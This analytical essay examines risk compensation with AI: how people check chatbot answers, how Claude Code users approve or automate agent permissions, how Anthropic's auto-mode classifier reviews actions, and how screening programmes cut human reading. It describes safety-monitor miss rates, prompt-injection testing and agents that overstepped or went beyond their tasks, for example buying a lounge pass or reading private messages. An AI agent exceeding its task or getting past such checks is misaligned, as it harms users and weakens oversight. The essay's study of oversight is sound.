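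When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker cuts checking from about 12 minutes per document to 4. Had the worker kept checking for 12 minutes, the rate of errors that get through would have fallen to about 0.17%. Instead, the worker saves time and just as many errors get through as before, so the offset is 100%. As with Trammell's lab when k is 0, this looks like risk homeostasis but comes from weighing tradeoffs. Harm starts to fall only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. The 100% offset depends on how quickly people find errors, and Lijo shows that it doesn't hold under some other assumptions.

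In this model, trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per document but loses about 33 overall once the extra errors are counted. (This assumes the AI makes enough errors for even this worker to check a little.) A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

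People say they check more when more is at stake. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check an AI's response, though people didn't verify answers consistently. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) quotes one person who checks links "when I'm using the information for a consequential task" and another who feels that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

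Checking also works better if people can tell which answers need it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured how often people clicked links and searched the web before accepting an AI's answer. They checked wrong answers about as often as right ones with an ordinary display. With one way of showing the model's uncertainty, they averaged 0.34 web searches when the AI was wrong and 0.16 when it was right.

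### What people do when the AI is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model that gave the advice nearly always got them wrong.

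In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence, which one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

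In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. These incentives helped a little:

- *Asking the AI.* In the two experiments where people chose whether to see the advice, they asked for it on 4.5–4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.3–5.4.
- *Accuracy.* People with AI got 14–17% of the questions right, up from 7–11%.
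- *Declining.* In two experiments, people with AI declined 7–8% of the time, up from 1–2%. In the third, there was no clear change. People in those two experiments who had the same incentives but no AI declined about 40% of the time.

Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI and incentives had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right only 17% of the time and lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. Mistaken trust in the advice seems to have been the main problem, which would explain why paying people to be careful didn't help more.

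These experiments compare having an AI with not having one, so they don't show how people respond when an AI improves. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers. They say it is unknown whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied tasks on which the AI was correct about two-thirds of the time. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors at Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was being deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short explanation. In a third condition, Gemini split each question into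 smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

Three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted. The table shows how often it was correct.

| Questions | Without help | With Sonnet | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong on its own | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

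Overall accuracy barely changed because people's gains on the questions the AI got right offset their losses on the ones it got wrong. But the lower rows matter more for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose harm occurs only when both the person and the AI are wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of questions when people worked without help, and about 28% when they had Sonnet's suggestions. A company that tracked only its reviewers' average accuracy would miss this increase.

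The comparison has two weaknesses. The AI errors in the table are those the model made when it answered alone, and the advice people saw didn't always contain the same wrong answer. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

Trust may not be the only cause either. On questions about deception where Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, much worse than guessing. The interface hid which answer Sonnet preferred, so people weren't simply deferring to its choice. Sonnet's wrong answers may have looked more convincing than the right one, in which case telling people to trust the AI less wouldn't solve the problem.

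How an AI presents its help also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it gave its verdict and a confidence score, but not when it gave only search results and extracts, which left them to reach their own conclusion.

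### Does a more reliable AI get less scrutiny?

People who trust an AI more accept more of its answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the AI's answers were correct, and people who used a second AI tool to help judge them accepted significantly more than 70%. Across all participants, trust and acceptance correlated at 0.57. The correlation doesn't show that trust caused people to accept more answers, or whether they checked the answers before accepting them.

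People's stated trust in an AI can also be a poor guide to how they work with it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent a measure of leaving from certain variables and then "predict" it from the same variables, which gave an impressive but meaningless score. This flaw appeared in the work of 11 of the 15 people who submitted a trained model.

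In a study of 20 people, those who trusted the AI agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better or worse on average. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who delegated more in practice finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Because the sample was small, Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

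*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested whether an AI's reliability changes how carefully people check. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs and decided whom to interview for a job that required strong maths. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI tools that differed in reliability, and told them how accurate their tool was. They had practice rounds to get used to the tool and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

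The table shows the results after practice, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI tool | Time per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% tool, which fits the idea that people take less care with a more reliable system. But recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no AI, so the clearer effect is that the weaker tool made people work harder. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of a CV, and this didn't clearly differ between recruiters with the two tools.

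The evidence is weak for the paper's best-known claim, that recruiters did worse with the better AI. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap was borderline significant (p = 0.05–0.06) on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision. But if recruiters had used both tools the same way, ten extra points of AI accuracy should have improved their decisions at least somewhat. Their decisions did not improve, which suggests that a difference in how they used the tools offset much of the expected gain, but the margin of error is too wide to say how much.

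Recruiters with the better tool overruled it too often. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they made about 74% of decisions correctly, but would have made about 85% correctly by always following the tool. They did follow it more often than the other group followed the weaker tool, but the economist's phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" wrongly suggests that they followed it too readily. A recruiter who spends 19 seconds on a CV may not see enough to know when the AI is wrong. Such a recruiter could do better by looking harder or by deferring more, and in this task deferring would have been easier and more accurate.

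Collins also notes that the tools' descriptions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that people react much to the difference between 75% and 85%, and suspects that the accuracy result wouldn't replicate. He is more optimistic about the time result.

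Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. They were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had given it, even though the error was the same. Trust may not be the only reason, since teachers might also feel less responsible for a machine's decision. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) that secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. Those experiments measured whether people were right, which doesn't show how carefully they checked the AI's answers.

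Lijo changed only the advertised reliability, but his reviewers were AI models. They checked business briefs that another AI had drafted, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The result matches his theory, but the instructions gave the reviewer the costs of checking and of errors, which people at work rarely know.

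Few studies seem to have directly tested risk compensation with AI assistants. Dell'Acqua's experiment comes closest because it varied the AI's reliability and measured recruiters' effort, but each recruiter used only one tool, so nobody got used to an AI and then received a safer version, as ChatGPT's users do. In Chen and Zhang's balloon experiments, people took more risk with a more reliable decision aid, but they had no AI answers to check.

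Practice with the same AI can also make people better at checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed an AI agent's work for hidden defects more effectively in a second round than in the first.

### Do warnings make people check more?

Warnings might help people who can't tell which answers are wrong. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second AI model and flags problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented facts. Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed it for a two-week field study. The extension recorded problems without showing them in the first week and displayed warnings in the second.

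Of the 45 participants, 44 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their ratings of how often chatbots are correct also fell slightly. Their behaviour changed much less. They typed a request for a source, a question to check a fact or a challenge to the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week, when the flags were hidden, and 10.8% in the second. The increase wasn't statistically significant. People challenged or corrected the chatbot more often, but they asked for sources less often.

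The chat logs wouldn't show whether people checked answers outside the chat, but people didn't report doing more of that either. In the second week, they gave lower ratings for how often they verified important information elsewhere, checked cited sources, asked follow-up questions, compared different models and looked for other viewpoints. Only the drop in looking for other viewpoints was statistically clear.

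One explanation is that users let the tool do some of their checking. One user said that it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Another said of using chatbots afterwards, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." This would be risk compensation in response to a safeguard, and it could be risky because the tool is unreliable. In 25 of 100 test conversations, it disagreed with the researchers about whether there was any problem.

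Checking less because of such a tool can be sensible and still increase harm. Suppose the importer, who has errors in 5% of her summaries, uses a warning tool that flags 400 out of every 1,000 summaries, including 40 of the 50 that contain errors. Only 10 of the 600 unflagged summaries are wrong, which is below her 2% threshold, so she checks only the flagged ones. If her checks still catch half of the errors, she finds 20 and misses 30, compared with 25 missed when she checked everything. Missed errors rise by a fifth, but her total cost per 1,000 summaries falls from $35,000 to $34,000 because she does 600 fewer checks. If she skips the unflagged summaries, the tool reduces harm only when its warnings help her find more than 25 of the 40 errors in the flagged ones, instead of 20.

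The field study can't show whether its users did something similar because it had no control group, so the changes between the two weeks could reflect different tasks or fading interest in the study. When asked again two to three weeks later, 26 of the 45 said they now verified answers more than before the study when using chatbots without the tool, and two said they verified less. These are self-reports, but they raise the possibility that warnings teach people to check, and that the benefit appears only once the warnings stop.

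## Do users give AI agents more freedom with experience?

An AI agent can act on its own mistakes, for instance by deleting the wrong folder, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. The agent's user therefore has to step in before a mistaken action or soon after it, and permission prompts make it possible to do so beforehand. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user's permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the internet.

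Answering prompts is tedious, but users can approve actions in advance. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes settings that range from manual mode to one that skips almost every prompt, which the company recommends only for isolated machines. Between these, a user can let Claude edit files without asking, or can set a rule that always allows a certain kind of command. If the contract importer had an agent pay her suppliers, she could approve each payment or let the agent pay any invoice under $500. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of agent products and research, found that every method companies use to reduce prompts either widens what the agent may do without asking or relies on a correctly configured sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage.

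### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users used full automatic approval more often but also interrupted Claude more. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

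People may supervise agents less as they get used to them, since twice as many sessions run without anyone seeing each action beforehand. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that people supervise differently. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets Claude run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily show that users become more vigilant, because more automatic approval could cause it alone. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, increasing the share of automatically approved sessions from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if people watch each kind as closely as before. A better test would compare new and experienced users within automatically approved sessions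 only.

Users' reasons for interrupting aren't much help in judging risk either. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done.

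Users also tend to interrupt an agent after it has started acting. This is often fine because people can test code and undo changes before releasing it. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although a few irreversible actions can still do most of the harm.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but the rise could also occur because people who don't use automatic approval drop out sooner. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the start. Suppose one newcomer in five always uses it, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the first group are 2.7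 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who get there. Following the same individuals over time would distinguish this effect from growing trust.

At the time, Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may just have taken a while to set it up the way they wanted.

A user's 750th session often uses a better model than her tenth, which could explain some of the extra freedom she gives the agent. Anthropic has some evidence that new models weren't the main cause. The longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than each release. But people may take weeks to notice that a model has improved, which would smooth out the jumps. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds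 throughout, and the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January.

Some of the added freedom was probably justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with users' trust rising in line with its performance, although the success rate doesn't measure whether it completed tasks safely.

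### A classifier takes over the approvals

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, Claude Code sends actions to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. The classifier is a second AI model that blocks actions it rates as too dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged. After a block, Claude tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back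 to the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the new default partly by reporting that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since they would be right to approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan simply because they want something else.

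Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing the agent's actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

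Anthropic then tested whether people catch dangerous commands when they do see a prompt. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped little, because they caught only six commands that it missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The simple two-checker model, in which a person and an AI miss hazards independently, would therefore overestimate the value of keeping both.

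Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The agent hadn't become any safer, so the drop looks like complacency, similar to how some drivers pay less attention after weeks of using car automation. However, long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways, such as the task or the kind of person doing it.

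The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on clearly dangerous commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped during its employees' work. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Auto mode therefore makes work much safer for users who had switched off all checks, but may make it less safe for those who had caught nearly every mistake themselves.

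### Is the new safeguard being offset?

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model scored how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

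Take these figures at face value and suppose that every 100 sessions with manual approval include 6.3 with serious harm. If people switch to auto mode and change nothing else, this falls to 2.4. If they also run more sessions, total harm rises again:

| Sessions after the switch | Sessions with serious harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0% |
| 125 | 3.0 | 15% |
| 200 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 263 | 6.3 | 100% |
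| 400 | 9.6 | 185% |

Exposure would have to grow about 2.6-fold (6.3 ÷ 2.4) to cancel the gap, and only growth caused by the safeguard counts towards the offset. Use of agents is rising anyway as models improve. Anthropic reports that the share of code projects on GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees. Neither figure shows how much of the growth came from auto mode.

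The best hint about whether auto mode leads people to run more sessions is Anthropic's report that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposals to add code to a project). If auto mode also led them to run 25% more sessions, the offset would be about 15%. But sessions may not have increased by the same percentage as pull requests, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive.

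Auto mode also leads to longer runs. These don't need to go into the calculation separately if the 2.4% already comes from sessions of that length. But the calculation can't account for people giving the agent more dangerous work. If a company gives Claude access to its customer database for the first time because auto mode seems safe, each failure can do more damage, and the gain could disappear even if the number of sessions doesn't increase. Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. But at Gusto, another company, auto mode replaced something riskier, because tired engineers had been moving towards skipping permission checks entirely.

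The bigger problem is that the published figures cover only flagged sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions would be flagged and seriously harmful, compared with 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage is larger than in the published figures.

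Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval will look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic says that auto mode did better at every level of severity it tested, so this difference in work is less likely to explain the whole result, but it still could.

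Anthropic's rollout of the new default offers a better comparison. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers could compare how harm per account changed in the two groups, much as economists used the different dates of American seat belt laws. They would need to examine a random sample of all sessions, including any new kinds of work that people took on. Enterprise customers differ from individuals in many ways, but users didn't choose when the default changed.

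Anthropic is judging its own product here, and it benefits when people use Claude more, though it hired outside companies for some tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied simulated attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Neither company measured what people do once they have the safeguard.

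### Why people stop reading the prompts

Independent studies suggest that users often approve agents' requests out of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

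Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof that someone wants the same action approved in future. The rise in automatic approval in Anthropic's study may likewise partly reflect people getting tired of prompts rather than trusting the agent more.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports about agents and people's files, and automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them. That count can't show whether automatic approval makes harm more likely, because it leaves out automatically approved sessions in which nothing went wrong.

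Some people seem to give agents more freedom because a safeguard protects them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards limited risky actions. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention constantly. These respondents are describing risk compensation, which may be sensible here, since a mistake inside a sandbox usually does little harm.

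Users are still more careful with some requests than others, though. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured which of an agent's actions people approve. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on,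 which included all seven that went beyond the task. A third group first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People who handled every approval themselves let through 40% of the seven actions. Those with the AI reviewer saw only 10 prompts instead of 18 but were no stricter, letting through 46%. The group with rules let through 60%. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and when the agent asked about one of the seven actions, they said yes 67% of the time.

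Setting rules may have made people feel protected and so think less about each request. That would be risk compensation, but Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also assigned some people to the rules group without randomisation. And going beyond the task isn't always harmful. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might appreciate.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

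*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people get tired of prompts, that using agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them, and that agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can follow. On this view, the more capable the agent is, the less prepared its user will be for the rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation" in 1983.

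They add that companies could make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as a success, training may teach the agent to write more summaries like it, giving the user even less reason to look closely.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs its user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The difference from search engines makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Much of the evidence for their claim comes from other kinds of AI use and from older automation. Researchers could test the claim more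 directly by planting errors in agents' work.

Mitchell and colleagues' practical advice is closer to Anthropic's than the paper's title suggests. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, because the added friction wouldn't necessarily improve safety. Mitchell and colleagues want to save human attention for consequential decisions, let people review finished batches of work, and give them breaks. The two groups differ more over whether experienced users still supervise well, which can't be determined from the interruption data.

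People who make every decision themselves can still let an agent's preference determine most of them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their decisions. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a failure to catch errors.

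### Agents with access to personal accounts

Most of this evidence comes from programmers. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students who had little experience with agents and had never used OpenClaw, the study's general-purpose agent. Each student used it for five everyday tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average rating was 4.65 for emailing a professor, but between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

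The researchers rated one of those four, checking which version of an assignment to submit, as higher in stakes than the email. But the student could check the agent's answer before submitting, whereas nobody could take back the email. All 20 students were troubled that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send it once written. Students also tended to hesitate to use the agent with their real personal accounts.

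Each student had only one session of about 45 minutes, so the study can't show whether this caution lasts. Consumer agents can now access the kinds of accounts the students were hesitant about, but that isn't evidence that people have become less cautious, since companies have many other reasons to offer such products.

If people who use agents for tasks such as email and payments supervise them less closely with experience, being able to interrupt an agent will protect these users less well than it protects programmers. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A user may interrupt her agent too late, after it has emailed a client or paid the wrong supplier.

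## Do organisations and AI developers spend safety gains on riskier uses?

A person who trusts an AI system more can check its work less or give it harder jobs. An organisation can also reorganise its work around the system. Suppose the contract importer's firm grows to 50 people and its AI summaries improve. The firm could stop having a second person read each contract, cut its legal team from four people to two, connect the AI to its customer records, or start selling contract reviews to other importers.

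Some of these changes are hard to reverse. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers must hire and train new ones before it can resume checking, whereas the importer can start again as soon as she finds an error. The people who make these decisions may also lose little if they turn out badly. A manager who cuts the legal team gets credit for the savings, while the owners or customers bear the losses from a bad contract, perhaps after the manager has left.

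People can be blamed for decisions they had no say in. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how an Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist in 2018 and struck and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible when a larger system fails. Managers who expect a human reviewer to take the blame have less reason to give that reviewer enough time, which is moral hazard within a single organisation.

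Organisations also rely on a good safety record to justify uses it doesn't cover. According to the same paper, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

But organisations often cut precautions when nothing has become safer. Under schedule pressure, the US Navy removed safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was later lost. NASA came to treat warning signs on the Challenger shuttle as normal because earlier flights had ended well, which looks more like complacency spread across an organisation. We can attribute a cut to a safety gain only if we have some reason to think the organisation would otherwise have kept the precaution.

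### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Medicine has the best measurements of an organisation removing a check because AI can do part of the checking. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or AI-supported screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

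Radiologists' reading work fell by 44.2%, about what would be expected with roughly 90% of mammograms going to a single reader. If 90 of every 100 mammograms need one reading and 10 need two, radiologists do 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 needed to read every mammogram twice.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for workload and cancers found come from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

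| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in cancers found is statistically clear, but the 12% fall in interval cancers that made the headlines could be due to chance, as the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), although that difference wasn't formally tested.

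Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers would have brought no benefit if the extra ones had all been harmless, so the result is good news mainly because interval cancers didn't rise.

The screening programme cut its reading by almost half with no apparent loss of safety, but it may have missed some of the safety gain that AI could have brought. To measure that, the trial would have needed a third group with both AI support and two radiologists for every mammogram. For example, if interval cancers in that group had fallen to 1.40 per 1,000, the expected reduction would have been 0.36 per 1,000. The actual reduction was 0.21, so the offset would have been about 42%.

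Health services already had a reason to want fewer mammogram readings, because they are short of radiologists, and AI lets them consider making the cut. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see staff shortages as a particular reason to adopt the system. Gommers told AJMC that it could free radiologists for other work and might shorten waiting times. The freed hours may prevent harm to other patients, which the mammography figures don't measure.

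According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's national programme also reduced reading work with AI, by 33.5%, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false alarms fell.

The next step would be to drop the remaining radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found about 2% fewer, which was still within the trial's margin. A health service could move to AI alone through several changes that each look acceptable. If three successive changes each raised interval cancers by 10%, each could pass a sufficiently large trial that allowed a 20% increase over the previous arrangement, but interval cancers would end up 33% higher. Comparing every new arrangement with the original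 double reading would reveal the total increase.

MASAI is reassuring partly because the researchers planned the reduction in human readings in advance, kept two readers for the highest-risk mammograms and counted the cancers that screening missed. A hospital that dropped its second reader to save money, used a different AI system and didn't track missed cancers would have much less reason for confidence. The trial enrolled women over about 20 months, so it also can't show how well radiologists read mammograms after many years of working with AI.

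### Colonoscopies on the days without AI

A colonoscopy study examined how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark possible ones on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

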